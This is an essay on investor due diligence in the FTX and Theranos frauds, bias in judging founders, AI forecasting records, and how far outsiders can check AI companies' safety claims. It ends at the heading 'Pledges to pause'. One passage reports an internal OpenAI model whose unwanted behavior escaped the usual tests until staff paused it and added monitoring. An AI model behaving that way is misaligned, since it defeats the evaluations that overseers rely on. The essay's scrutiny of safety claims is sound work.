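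In the survey by Gompers and colleagues, the average venture firm considered about 100 companies for each one it invested in. It met the managers of 28 and began formal due diligence on about five. The average deal took 83 days to close, during which the firm spent 118 hours on due diligence and called ten references. Firms that invest in more mature companies, as FTX's backers did, reported calling 13 references and spending 184 hours, which is less than five weeks' work for one person. Of these late-stage investors, 37% said they often made decisions on gut feeling.

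### What FTX's investors asked

Michelle Bailhe, an investor at Sequoia Capital, spent months studying cryptocurrency exchanges before her firm backed FTX. According to *Sam Bankman-Fried Has a Savior Complex* (Fisher, 2022), a profile that Sequoia published on its website, she met every founder who would see her. But she assumed FTX didn't need money, so she approached Bankman-Fried only when he was already raising it. Sequoia's partners then met him on a hastily arranged Zoom call on a Friday afternoon in July 2021.

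Near the end of the call, the partner Alfred Lin asked Bankman-Fried about his long-term vision. Bankman-Fried said he wanted people to be able to do anything with their money inside FTX, including buy a banana. "I LOVE THIS FOUNDER," one partner typed in the chat. An FTX executive who walked over to congratulate Bankman-Fried found that he had been playing a video game throughout the call.

Sequoia made other checks besides the call. In Bloomberg's *Sequoia Capital regrets backing FTX but defends vetting process*, people familiar with a later call to Sequoia's own investors said that staff had reviewed unaudited financial statements and asked several times about Alameda Research, Bankman-Fried's trading firm. As late as May 2022, FTX assured Sequoia that the two companies were separate and that FTX's funds did not finance Alameda.

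Sequoia asked the right question but seems to have relied on the answer of the people it was checking. It could have asked for a list of every loan between FTX and Alameda and the terms of Alameda's account on the exchange, then had an accountant compare them with FTX's records. FTX might have forged the documents, but forging documents that match thousands of transactions is much harder than giving a reassuring answer.

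The three investors in the table risked large sums, but only small shares of the money they managed. The figures come from a Sequoia note reproduced in *VC giant Sequoia writes down $214 million investment in FTX to zero* (Mollman, 2022), a statement by the pension fund Ontario Teachers’, and Moguldom Nation's *Top Consulting Firm Bain & Co. Conducted Due Diligence on FTX*, which relays Bloomberg's reporting.

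| Investor | Amount | Share of the investor's money |
|---|---|---|
| Sequoia | $213.5m | Under 3% of one fund and under 1% of another |
| Ontario Teachers' | $95m | Under 0.05% of net assets |
| Tiger Global | $38m | About 0.3% of one fund |

Tiger Global paid the consulting firm Bain more than $100 million a year to research companies. When Bain researched FTX, it identified a risk in Bankman-Fried overseeing a large network of linked entities, but Tiger Global still thought the investment was sound. Tiger Global made 358 venture investments in 2021, or nearly one a day. At that pace, a firm can easily treat a warning that would take weeks to investigate as a general risk.

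Ontario Teachers' said it had worked with outside advisers on financial, regulatory, technical and other matters. Temasek, Singapore's state investment company, invested $275 million after eight months of due diligence, which it said included reviewing audited accounts that showed a profit. So some investors spent plenty of time on FTX, but apparently they didn't trace customers' money, or they did and FTX deceived them.

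The spreadsheets that FTX sent to potential investors should also have prompted more questions. In *Leaked FTX documents offer clues*, Beltran (2022) describes spending nearly two days on them. She found them confusing and in places mislabeled, and couldn't tell how FTX valued its tokens or liabilities when it calculated profits.

### A board without investors

Venture investors often take a board seat, which gives them a right to information after they invest. Gompers and colleagues found that such investors were relatively unwilling to negotiate over board control. FTX's backers got no seats. *Tech venture capital fueled FTX’s rise* (Carpenter, 2022) cites a Bloomberg report that the board consisted of Bankman-Fried, a former FTX executive and a lawyer in Antigua.

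Sequoia's investment would have bought roughly 1% of FTX, which was valued at $18 billion. An executive who had declined to invest told Beltran, "You don't get a board seat for 2%." FTX often raised money without a lead investor, who would normally take a larger stake and do more of the checking. In one round it raised $420.69 million, a figure chosen as a joke, from 69 investors. They invested about $6 million each on average, and each could hope that another investor had checked the accounts.

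A seat on FTX's board would have helped only an investor who was willing to annoy Bankman-Fried. Carpenter thinks that investors on the board would very plausibly have discovered the loans to Alameda. Perhaps they would have, but Theranos's directors had the right to see its laboratory and were still surprised to learn how it ran its tests.

### What the new chief executive found

John Ray took over FTX on November 11, 2022, the day it filed for bankruptcy. He had previously managed what was left of Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001 after an accounting fraud. In *Testimony of Mr. John J. Ray III*, Ray (2022) told Congress a month after the FTX filing that he had never seen "such an utter failure of corporate controls at every level of an organization".

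FTX had mixed customers' assets with Alameda's, and Alameda could borrow customers' deposits with no effective limit. Senior managers could access systems that held customers' assets, and no controls stopped them from redirecting the money. The group lacked complete documents for transactions involving nearly 500 investments. It also lacked finance and risk management staff, and had no "audited or reliable financial statements". That phrase is hard to reconcile with the audited accounts Temasek reviewed, unless Ray considered the audits worthless. According to the Irish Times column, FTX used two little-known auditing firms.

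An outside investor couldn't have found everything Ray did with control of the company and a team of forensic accountants, but could have uncovered some of it by emailing FTX a few questions. Fortune (2022) reports Ray's finding that many of the group's companies had never held a board meeting, so they could not have supplied genuine minutes to an investor who asked. FTX would also have had trouble meeting a request to speak to its head of risk management. Bankman-Fried was deceiving investors, but those who didn't ask still trusted FTX more than the available evidence justified.

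### The investor who looked at Alameda

Alexander Pack met Bankman-Fried in November 2018, before FTX opened. Pack was helping to run Dragonfly Capital, which was considering investing a couple of million dollars in Alameda. *In 2020 Sam Bankman-Fried tweeted about a VC ‘horror story’* (Beltran, 2022) quotes Pack as saying that Bankman-Fried "seemed like one of the smartest people I've ever met". Pack was as charmed as Sequoia's partners would later be, but his team still met Alameda's executives more than a dozen times over five or six months.

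During those months, Pack noticed that Alameda's profits were falling. Bankman-Fried explained that he and his senior staff were spending most of their time on a new exchange, while Alameda's trading ran more or less on autopilot. When Pack asked for a share of the exchange too, Bankman-Fried said it was a separate business and would cost more. Pack thought this was a "shell game", because the same people were building the exchange with Alameda's resources.

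Pack also learned, after months of asking, that trading errors had cost Alameda about $15 million and that several executives had left over the losses. Alameda had no auditor and showed him "chaotic spreadsheets". Bankman-Fried would not name the people who had lent Alameda its trading capital, because he feared they would withdraw it if they heard he was taking venture money. When Pack asked how he would handle that, Bankman-Fried said he would probably keep the investment secret from the lenders. Pack realized that Bankman-Fried could keep secrets from a new investor just as easily.

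Later investors in FTX could have followed up on most of these points.

| What Pack saw | What later investors could have requested |
|---|---|
| The same staff and resources served both businesses | Contracts and loans between FTX and Alameda |
| Alameda had no auditor | An audit covering both companies |
| Bankman-Fried hid the lenders' names | A list of Alameda's lenders, with permission to call them |
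| Executives had left after trading losses | Calls to people who had left, not chosen by FTX |

Calling former executives might have been the easiest check. Tara MacAulay, who helped found Alameda, wrote after the collapse that she and several others had left in April 2018, partly because of concerns about "risk management and business ethics". They might have refused to talk to an investor, but late-stage firms call 13 references on average and could have used one or two of those calls to try them.

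Bankman-Fried told Fortune that Dragonfly was the deceptive party and that Alameda rejected its offer as too low. He also said that Dragonfly asked a few months later to buy FTX's own token, FTT, at a much higher implied valuation. If that is true, Dragonfly was less alarmed than Pack later suggested. Pack said that negotiations "petered out", and he gave his account after FTX had failed, when doubts were easier to remember. Fortune did see some of the records Alameda had given him, though, including an admission that Alameda had kept poor records in its first few months.

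Pack never found fraud. He thinks it unfair to put all the blame on later investors, because a founder who lies is hard to catch and Bankman-Fried had probably learned from his talks with Pack how to hide the warning signs. But Carpenter cites a Semafor report that the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz turned FTX down partly because its partners didn't trust Bankman-Fried.

BlockFi lent money to Alameda even though its own risk staff had warned that the token FTT made up much of the security for the loans. If FTX failed, Alameda would be less able to repay and FTT would lose its value at the same time. A report on BlockFi's bankruptcy, covered in Blockworks' *BlockFi’s ‘reliance’ on Alameda, FTX led to ‘foreseeable losses’*, called the losses "foreseeable (actually foreseen)". FTX and Alameda defaulted on about $680 million.

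### Sequoia's apology and its defense

Sequoia wrote its investment down to zero two days before FTX filed for bankruptcy. It told its investors that it was "in the business of taking risk", that it had run a "rigorous due diligence process", and that FTX had made more than $250 million in operating income in 2021. Two weeks later, on the call that Bloomberg described, its partners apologized but defended their checks. One partner suggested that Sequoia might push start-ups to use one of the four largest accounting firms.

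Lin said in January 2023 that FTX had misled Sequoia. PYMNTS's *FTX Venture Backers Look to Deflect Crypto Diligence Scrutiny* quotes him as saying, "We asked, 'Are these two companies independent?' and we were told that they were." He was more troubled that he had worked with Bankman-Fried for a year and a half after investing and "still didn't see it", as he put it in *Sequoia Capital's Alfred Lin in his first public interview*. During that period, Sequoia could no longer have lost the deal by asking awkward questions.

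That June, he said he had gone over Sequoia's work "15 different ways" and that "we probably would have made the investment again". *How VCs could have avoided FTX* (2023), which quotes him, argues that even cursory due diligence should have uncovered huge problems. Both claims could be right, because an investor can miss something obvious and still have followed a profitable policy.

### Why checking less can pay

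Suppose a fund can invest $10 million in a start-up that has a 1-in-20 chance of returning fifty times the money and otherwise returns nothing. The stake is worth $25 million on average (0.05 × $500 million), so the average profit is $15 million. A 2% risk that the company is a fraud would cost the fund $0.2 million on average (0.02 × $10 million). Suppose also that a thorough check would catch any fraud, but the delay would lose the deal to a faster rival one time in ten. The delay would cost $1.5 million on average (0.1 × $15 million), over seven times what the check would save. The fund should wait for the check only if the risk of fraud is above about 15%.

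At a valuation of $18 billion, FTX was no longer that kind of bet, because a fiftyfold return would have required it to be worth $900 billion. Late-stage investors told Gompers and colleagues that they required 3.2 times their money on average, compared with 7.5 times for early-stage investors. The second column therefore shows a hypothetical late-stage investment with a 1-in-2 chance of returning four times the money.

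| | Early stage | Late stage |
|---|---|---|
| Stake | $10m | $200m |
| Average profit | $15m | $200m |
| Average cost of a 2% fraud risk | $0.2m | $4m |
| Average cost of losing one deal in ten | $1.5m | $20m |

A slow check still isn't worth doing, but one that causes no delay is worth up to $4 million to the late-stage investor, enough to buy a great deal of an accountant's time. When many investors share a round, each has less reason to fund a check. At a 2% risk of fraud, FTX's 69 investors together could have justified spending $8.4 million on checks, but each could justify only about $120,000.

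This defense depends on how often a delay loses the deal. Temasek took eight months and still got its shares. Fu and Taylor provide better evidence that investors at least behave as if competition makes them more likely to lose a deal by taking time to check. They used mobile phone location data to estimate how long investors and start-up employees spent in each other's offices before about 22,000 US deals. When twice as many other investors were meeting a start-up, the eventual investor spent 13% less time with it. Investment firms with twice as many recent deals per employee spent 22% less time.

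Less time in meetings was associated with more varied results, both good and bad, but in most of Fu and Taylor's tests it had no clear link to the average return. That supports the defense, since an investor with hundreds of stakes can tolerate varied results. But the data leave out phone and video calls, and spending longer with a founder isn't the same as checking the accounts. Using a simple model, Fu and Taylor also estimate that doubling the hours would add value equal to 6% of the sum invested, or nearly 20% under other assumptions. For the $10 million stake, that is between $0.6 million and $2 million, which might or might not cover the $1.5 million cost of delay.

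### Who bears the other losses

The fund's calculation leaves out other people's losses. If a fraud at the same start-up would cost its customers $500 million, a 2% risk of fraud costs them $10 million on average, far more than the $1.5 million the fund saves by not waiting. Customers would want the fund to check, but they don't make the decision. Most FTX customers eventually recovered the dollar value their accounts had when the exchange went bankrupt, but they waited more than two years and missed a steep rise in cryptocurrency prices.

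A careful investor's refusal can protect customers if it leaves the company short of money or if they hear about it. But Pack's doubts became public only after FTX collapsed, and other investors supplied the money in the meantime.

Sequoia's defense also works better for its investment than for the profile it published. A fund can sensibly put 3% of its money into a company it has only partly checked, because its other investments can absorb a loss. Readers who trusted FTX because Sequoia did had no diversified fund to protect them. Fisher's profile, which appeared seven weeks before the bankruptcy, said that FTX might come to rival the largest American banks. According to PYMNTS's *Sequoia Capital Loses $150M in FTX Collapse*, a Sequoia partner said in the profile that Bankman-Fried had a real chance of becoming the world's first trillionaire. The profile also explained that FTX wanted money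 from "credible sources" to set itself apart from disreputable competitors.

### What a funding round says about an AI company

Investors in an AI company may have examined its sales, costs and contracts for computing power. If so, a large funding round is fair evidence that the company has customers and can pay its bills for a while, but much weaker evidence that its safety claims are true. In the early-stage example, a fund could believe there was a 10% chance that the founder was lying and still be right to invest without checking.

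Investors also have less reason to check safety claims than sales figures. Suppose a company falsely says that it tested a model thoroughly for dangerous abilities before release, and the model later helps someone cause a disaster. The victims will bear most of the harm, and the investors can lose no more than their stake. Lawsuits, new regulation or lost customers could make that stake worthless, so a sensible investor would still want some evidence of testing. But an investor competing for a small share of a popular company may decide not to ask for it.

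Anyone who cites a funding round as a sign that an AI company is safe should be able to say which investor examined the safety tests and what that investor was allowed to see. If an investor's engineers had rerun some of the tests on the finished model, their support would be some evidence of safety. An investor who was impressed by the founder's answers on a video call, as Sequoia was with FTX, has learned little about whether the company is safe.

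## The opposite mistake: dismissing founders who are right

Theranos and FTX are well known because they turned out to be frauds. Many honest companies also have secrecy, charm and distinguished backers, but someone who studies only frauds may mistake these traits for signs of fraud. In 2016, according to Griffith (2022), start-up founders sang "Theranos doesn't represent, we are better" in a holiday video from the venture firm First Round Capital. They had an obvious interest in saying so, but one fraud is poor evidence of how common fraud is.

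### Lists chosen by outcome

Selection on the outcome means choosing cases because of how they ended and then looking for what they have in common. Many books about success do this. Jerker Denrell argues in *Vicarious Learning, Under-Sampling of Failure, and the Myths of Management* (2003) that failed companies disappear from view while the business press focuses on successful ones, which gives people false beliefs about good management. If bold bets make a few companies rich and bankrupt many more, someone who studies only the survivors will see that the rich ones were bold.

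In *Success stories cause false beliefs about success*, Lifchits, Anderson and colleagues (2021) tested how much such lists affect people. They showed all participants the same five start-ups, each worth more than $1 billion and founded by both a college graduate and a dropout. Spotify, for example, was founded by Martin Lorentzon, who graduated, and Daniel Ek, who didn't. Some participants saw only the graduate founder of each company, and others saw only the dropout. Participants then bet on either an unnamed graduate or an unnamed dropout, and could win $1 if the person they chose had founded a billion-dollar company.

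Of those who had seen graduates, 87% bet on the graduate, compared with 32% of those who had seen dropouts and 47% of those who had seen no examples. All 857 people in the analysis who had seen examples had correctly answered questions about how one-sided the examples were. Most were still at least "fairly confident" in their bets, and many gave reasons, such as that graduating takes persistence or that dropouts are more creative.

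The experiment tested only success stories, but a list of frauds probably affects readers in much the same way. If so, a warning that the list is one-sided won't protect them.

A fair sample would start before anyone knew the outcomes. Researchers might take every start-up that raised at least $50 million in a given year on a technical claim that outsiders couldn't check. They would use documents from that year to record how secretive each company was, who sat on its board and what its investors had examined. Then they would follow all the companies, including the honest successes, the honest failures and the frauds. Some companies would close or be sold before anyone tested their claims, and researchers who counted those as honest would underestimate fraud. Hu and Ma's study of accelerator pitches comes fairly close, since it started with applicants, but it tracked survival and funding rather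 than honesty.

### Hindsight

Hindsight bias also affects how people judge the cases that selection brings to their attention. It is the tendency to see an event as more predictable after learning that it happened. *When common cognitive biases impact debriefing conversations* recounts that the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff called it the "knew-it-all-along" effect. It is one of psychology's better-supported findings. *Complexity in simulation-based education* cites a review that identified more than 800 articles on it, in fields including financial forecasting and accident investigation.

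People also describe the same behavior differently once they know the result. Denrell told the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2004) that we tend to call a decision "visionary management" if it turned out well and "reckless behavior" if it didn't. Holmes's refusal to explain her technology looks sinister now, but a reporter would probably have called it shrewd if the tests had worked.

Hindsight bias doesn't appear in every measure. In *Older and younger adults' hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes*, participants rated outcomes as less foreseeable after learning them, but their memories of what they had expected shifted toward what happened. Ioannidis's published doubts about Theranos are therefore better evidence than doubts that people only remember having.

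### What a warning sign is worth

Suppose 100 founders are raising money, and 5 of them are frauds. A warning sign, such as refusing to let outsiders test the product, applies to 80% of the frauds and 10% of the 95 honest founders. It flags 4 frauds and 9 or 10 honest founders, so only about 30% of the people flagged are frauds.

About seven in ten founders who show the sign are honest. Someone who had studied only the five frauds might well assume that most are frauds, because four of the five showed it. Correcting that mistake requires knowing that 10% of honest founders also show the sign, which can be learned only by studying honest founders.

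The sign is still useful, because it raises the chance of fraud from 5% to 30%, which is reason enough to ask for proof.

After being fooled, a skeptic can demand more evidence before believing anyone, or get better at telling true claims from false ones. The table compares these two responses using the same 100 founders.

| | Frauds flagged (of 5) | Honest founders flagged (of 95) | Share of those flagged who are frauds |
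|---|---|---|---|
| The original sign | 4 | 9.5 | 30% |
| Demanding more of everyone | 5 | 38 | 12% |
| Telling them apart better | 4 | 1.9 | 68% |

In the second row, the skeptic distrusts any founder who keeps anything important secret, which means all the frauds and 40% of the honest founders. In the third, the skeptic finds a question that 80% of frauds but only 2% of honest founders would refuse to answer.

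Demanding more is sometimes reasonable. An investor who can back only three companies loses little by turning away 38 honest founders, because 57 other honest founders remain. But a columnist who denounced everyone in the second row would be wrong about 38 of 43 people.

### Harder to convince, or better at judging

Psychologists who study misinformation separate the same two changes. *Who Falls for Misinformation and Why?* distinguishes "truth sensitivity", the ability to tell true from false, from the "acceptance threshold", how much it takes for someone to judge a claim true. An experiment that tests only false claims can't separate the two, because people would reject more of those claims if either one rose.

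The Bad News Game is an online game that teaches players the tricks people use to spread false stories. An earlier study found that playing it lowered belief in false tweets, but it used 18 false tweets and only 3 true ones. Graham, Skov and colleagues (2023), in *Mixed News about the Bad News Game*, repeated the study four times with 353 students in all, using 24 false tweets and 8 true ones. Belief in the false tweets fell by 0.58 standard deviations and belief in the true ones by 0.51, so players had become more skeptical of both, with no sign that they were better at telling true tweets from false ones.

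*Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism* (Hoes, Aitken and colleagues, 2024) found a similar pattern among 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong. Fact-checks, tips for spotting fake news and news reports about misinformation mostly reduced belief in false claims, but also reduced belief in true ones. The effects were clear in the United States and Poland but not in Hong Kong, and in the United States they had disappeared a week later.

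*A signal detection theory meta-analysis of psychological inoculation against misinformation* (Simchon, Zipori and colleagues, 2026) reached a more hopeful conclusion. It reanalyzed 33 experiments with 37,025 participants and found that games and videos of this kind consistently made people better at telling the two apart. Co-author Sander van der Linden helped develop the Bad News Game, but the analysis covers about a hundred times as many people as Graham's. Researchers still disagree about how much such training helps.

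Most people may not need to become more suspicious. *Spotting false news and doubting true news*, which combines results from 194,438 participants in 40 countries, found that participants rated true news as much more accurate than false news. They were slightly better at rejecting false stories than at accepting true ones. But founders' claims are probably harder to judge than headlines, because a false claim about a new battery can be as plausible as a true one.

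### How coverage changed after Theranos

Reporters who had praised technology companies did become more suspicious. Roush (2021), in *How Elizabeth Holmes soured the media on Silicon Valley*, quotes a *New York Times* article in which Erin Griffith and Erin Woo called the Theranos revelations "a turning point in the tech press" that ended a decade of largely positive coverage. They wrote that coverage of technology companies generally became more probing afterwards. But they also mention Facebook's role in the 2016 election, scandals at Uber and the industry's growing power, any of which could have had the same effect without Theranos.

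Measurements suggest that the change began much earlier. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a US think tank, analyzed 250 technology articles from three national newspapers. Its *Tech Reporting Too Pessimistic About Tech* (2017) reports that clearly positive articles fell from 15 in 1986, or 60% of that year's sample, to 4 in 2013, or 16%. The figures imply only 25 articles in each of those years, but a fall that large is unlikely to be chance.

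The study ends in 2013, when Theranos had only just opened to the public, so it can't measure what happened after the exposé. It also seems to contradict the decade of positive coverage that Griffith and Woo describe. This may be because ITIF counted articles about technology in general, while Griffith and Woo were thinking of articles about companies. ITIF's *Why So Sad* (2017) found that positive claims came more often from the private sector, and claims about problems more often from civil society and government. A profile that relies on a founder would therefore tend to be more positive than an article about technology and jobs.

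Later studies cover narrower subjects. Lane, Overbye-Thompson and Gagrčin (2024) analyzed more than 14,000 US political news stories about social media from 2006 to 2021 and found that their language grew more anxious, angry and moral. The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* describes a study of three newspapers from 2020 to 2023, which found their AI coverage more critical than people had assumed. Neither study isolates the effect of Theranos.

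A harsher tone does not show that reporters were judging companies better. To find out, researchers would have to check whether articles became more accurate about honest companies as well as dishonest ones.

### Who was right about AI

AI is a good test of the opposite mistake because many forecasts about it gave dates and can now be scored. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. The general public and superforecasters (people with excellent records of predicting world events) underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd estimates that events they expected within six months usually took six to 18 months.

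Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach combined annualized revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but they had reached $100 billion by July. Todd, who was more optimistic than most, predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics, by the end of 2026. It scored 94% by September. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve a major open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI system's solution to one of the prize problems, about the equations that describe how fluids flow, and by October AI had solved hundreds of other open problems.

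An earlier tournament, which asked its questions in 2022, had a similar result. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave 8.6%. AI reached that standard in July 2025. Both groups were too optimistic about green hydrogen and about capturing carbon dioxide from the air, so they weren't pessimistic about all technology.

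The AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) seems to contradict Todd. By August 2026 this website had settled five prominent predictions and marked four as missed, including three from company leaders. Dario Amodei had predicted that AI would write 90% of code by 2025, Elon Musk that it would be smarter than any human by the end of that year, and Sam Altman that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025.

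Five forecasts is a small sample, and the site picks the loudest, which are likely to be the most extreme. It also counts a prediction that comes true six months late as a miss, just like one that never comes true. *2025 in AI predictions* marks Aidan McLau's forecast as false. He gave a 60% chance that an OpenAI model would solve a Millennium Prize problem in 2025. OpenAI published its solution less than a year after that deadline, while the median researcher had expected to wait almost three decades.

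Still, a leader who says six months when the answer is 18 is wrong by a factor of three, and an investor or official who planned around the date could lose a lot of money. Even enthusiasts who tried to be precise predicted progress that was too fast. The scenario *AI 2027*, published in 2025, forecast especially rapid progress. *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026), by Lifland and Kokotajlo, who both worked on the scenario, found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. They later revised that figure to about 75%. Discounting company leaders' dates somewhat would have worked well, but dismissing the predictions as marketing would have been a bad mistake.

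### Two dismissals

Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, was one of the few people who foresaw AI's progress in mathematics. Todd reports that when Schmidt made the forecast in July 2025, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called it "pure fantasy". AI reached gold-medal standard at the Olympiad that same month. The evidence didn't justify near-certainty that Schmidt was wrong, though a careful person could still have doubted him because competition problems have known answers and open problems don't.

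Marcus did much better with a narrower prediction. He said that by the end of 2025 no single AI system would solve more than four of the specific tasks on a list he had helped to set, and *2025 in AI predictions* marks this as correct.

Jeff Bezos is a better-known case. In May 1999 the financial weekly *Barron's* ran a cover story, "Amazon.bomb", that questioned whether his company could ever make money against larger competitors. In June 2000 Ravi Suria, a bond analyst at Lehman Brothers, warned that Amazon could run out of cash within a year unless it raised more. Amazon reported its first quarterly profit for the last three months of 2001 and later became one of the most valuable companies in the world.

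Suria's warning was more reasonable than it looks in hindsight. He relied on published accounts that showed heavy losses, and he said what would have to happen for the company to survive. Amazon's shares also lost most of their value between the *Barron's* cover and the fall of 2001. People misjudged Bezos when they took these concerns as proof that his business could never work.

Founders like to point out that people once laughed at Bezos too. That example was also chosen by outcome, because it leaves out the founders who were laughed at and then failed.

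### Why a good forecaster may be wrong about safety

AI leaders' record of predicting what models can do is a reason to take their next such prediction seriously, but a much weaker reason to believe them when they say a model is safe.

The Forecasting Research Institute looked for a similar connection among the forecasters in its 2022 tournament. People who were more accurate on short-term questions were no more likely to hold any particular view of long-term dangers to humanity, such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. So neither optimists nor pessimists about these dangers can cite better short-term forecasting as evidence for their view. The finding doesn't show which view is right, and only 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers.

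Skill may not carry over even between closely related subjects. *Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 2026) reviews predictions that Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters behind *AI 2027*, made in 2021 about the world of 2026. His technical forecasts mostly held up, including his prediction that chatbots would develop into agents, but he expected far more AI propaganda and political persuasion than there was. Nardo credits forecasters like Kokotajlo with anticipating problems in making AI behave as intended, so technical skill may help with some safety questions, although Kokotajlo, unlike AI lab leaders, was not selling the models he made predictions about.

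A company leader has different incentives. Exaggerating what the next model can do may attract investors, but customers will find out within weeks of its release. Overstated safety claims may also attract customers and keep regulators away, and the company may profit for years before anyone finds out.

Feedback is also much slower. Suppose a leader says a model has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of contributing to a disaster, when the true chance is 1 in 20, fifty times as high. The chance of three years without a disaster is still about 86% (0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95), and the leader would then appear to have been right.

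## Which AI safety claims can be checked from outside

Theranos kept its analyzers away from outside testers, but anyone can test a public AI model. Researchers at Stanford and elsewhere run the same safety tests on many companies' models and publish the scores. An AI company that lies about how a released model behaves is therefore more likely to be caught than Theranos was.

Outsiders can't test a model that a company uses only internally, or watch what its staff do. OpenAI has described unwanted behavior by an internal model that was built to work alone for very long periods and had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. The company's usual tests missed the behavior, but staff noticed it during limited internal use. They paused access, wrote new tests, strengthened the safeguards and then restored access under monitoring. The public learned of this because OpenAI chose to publish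 it, and outsiders can't tell how many similar episodes companies have kept quiet.

### Four kinds of safety claim

A safety claim is a statement by an AI company about the risks of its models or about its own precautions, commitments or motives. How far an outsider can check such a claim depends largely on who holds the evidence.

| Kind of claim | Evidence that would settle it | Who holds most of it |
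|---|---|---|
| Commitment: what the company will do | Records of what it did when the time came | The company |
| Report: what the company has done | Logs, budgets, dates and staff testimony | The company and its staff |
| Finding: how dangerous a model is | The full test results, and repeat tests on the same model | The company, though anyone can test a released model |
| Motive: why the company acts as it does | Private messages, and choices that cost the leader something | The leader and a few confidants |

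Vague wording can make a commitment hard to check even when the evidence is available. Google DeepMind has committed to take precautions once a model speeds up AI research enough. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) reports that the threshold was originally "substantially accelerating" progress, with doubling the 2020–2024 rate as an example. A later version compares progress only with "historical rates", though Google DeepMind's announcement described its thresholds as "sharpened". An outsider with good data could have argued that AI had doubled the rate of progress, but would struggle to show that a model had passed a threshold with no number.

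Reports of completed work can be just as vague. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that it had met its goal of launching "moonshot" research projects aimed at finding much stronger ways to protect its systems from theft. A company can truthfully say it has launched a project whether two people are working on it or two hundred. Anthropic's budgets and staff lists would show how much work was under way. Anthropic did replace the goal with more detailed ones for the projects.

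Anthropic has also reported its own lapses. In October 2024 it disclosed that it had finished a round of tests three days late, and that some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. These admissions are more credible than boasts because a company has little reason to invent them, but they are weak evidence that there were no larger lapses.

Findings about risk often depend on judgment. In February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, which it had earlier described as the ability to do all of an entry-level researcher's work. Outsiders could test the released model on research tasks, but Anthropic knew far more about how its own researchers used it. The company conceded that ruling out the threshold required assessments "more subjective than we would like". If a model can do nine-tenths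 of a junior researcher's job, the company selling it decides how much the remaining tenth matters.

Motives are the hardest to check, because a person who cares about safety can also care about money and control, so almost any conduct is consistent with caring about safety. In his lawsuit against OpenAI, Elon Musk presented himself as a leading advocate for AI safety. OpenAI replied that he had been content with a for-profit OpenAI when he thought he could control it, according to Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026). Sam Altman testified that only a for-profit structure could raise enough money, as Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) reports. The jury sided with OpenAI, and Musk said he would appeal, according to KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk* (2026). A court, unlike a reporter, can question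 both men under oath, but jurors can reject a legal claim without deciding which man cares more about safety.

AI companies judge most of these claims themselves. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) notes that AI labs write their own safety standards and decide whether they have met them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that outside assessments of whether companies follow their safety frameworks remain limited, partly because there are no standardized external audits.

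### OpenAI's pledge of computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI announced Superalignment, a team meant to work out how to control AI systems smarter than all humans combined. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the company's chief scientist, led it with the researcher Jan Leike. OpenAI promised the team "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". "Compute" means computing power, which AI researchers need for their experiments.

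OpenAI disbanded the team ten months later, after both leaders resigned. In *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, Kahn (2024) reported for *Fortune* that the team had never received anything close to 20%, according to about half a dozen people familiar with its work. They said that researchers could ask for more computing power between quarterly budget reviews, but that senior managers routinely rejected the team's requests. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions.

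His sources were anonymous, and some may have resented how OpenAI had treated the team. But they agreed on the main point, and Leike had already written publicly that "sometimes we were struggling for compute". The sources disagreed about timing. Five said the problems got worse after Sutskever voted to fire Altman in November 2023, while another said they had existed from the start.

One source also told Kahn that the team never learned how OpenAI would calculate the 20%. It could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% in each, or 1% or 2% in each of the first three years and the rest in the fourth. OpenAI was far behind by the time it disbanded the team if it meant 20% each year, but a team that had received 1% was on schedule if most of the 20% was due in the fourth year.

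The pledge was also smaller than it sounded, because it covered only the computing power that OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If the company's total grew tenfold by 2027, the promised amount would be 2% of the new total. Tech Brew, summarizing a *New Yorker* investigation, puts the team's share at around 1% to 2%, on the oldest hardware. If that figure is a share of a much larger later total, OpenAI fell less short of its pledge, but its computing power is unlikely to have grown tenfold in the ten months the team existed.

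In a 2024 letter published by the Office of Senator Schatz, a group of US senators asked whether OpenAI would honor the promise and, if not, what percentage of its computing power it was devoting to AI safety research. OpenAI replied that it would continue to uphold the promise, NDTV reports. On August 1 Altman wrote that the company was committed to giving at least 20% to "safety efforts across the entire company", and described this as what it had said the previous July.

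The new wording is much easier to satisfy. In 2023 OpenAI promised the computing power to an effort to control superhuman AI, but "safety efforts" could also include testing whether today's chatbot gives offensive answers. The company may have had good scientific reasons for the change. After Leike resigned, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described an approach that put much more weight on testing models under development than on theories about future ones. But experiments on current models need computing power too, so the change doesn't explain why managers refused the team's requests.

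On the available evidence, OpenAI did not give the Superalignment team what most people would have thought it promised. Outsiders can't tell whether it is keeping the broader promise, which runs until July 2027. OpenAI could have avoided most of this uncertainty by announcing the number of chip-hours, a minimum for each year and a list of the work that would count. It could still publish the amount used so far.

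### Pledges to pause

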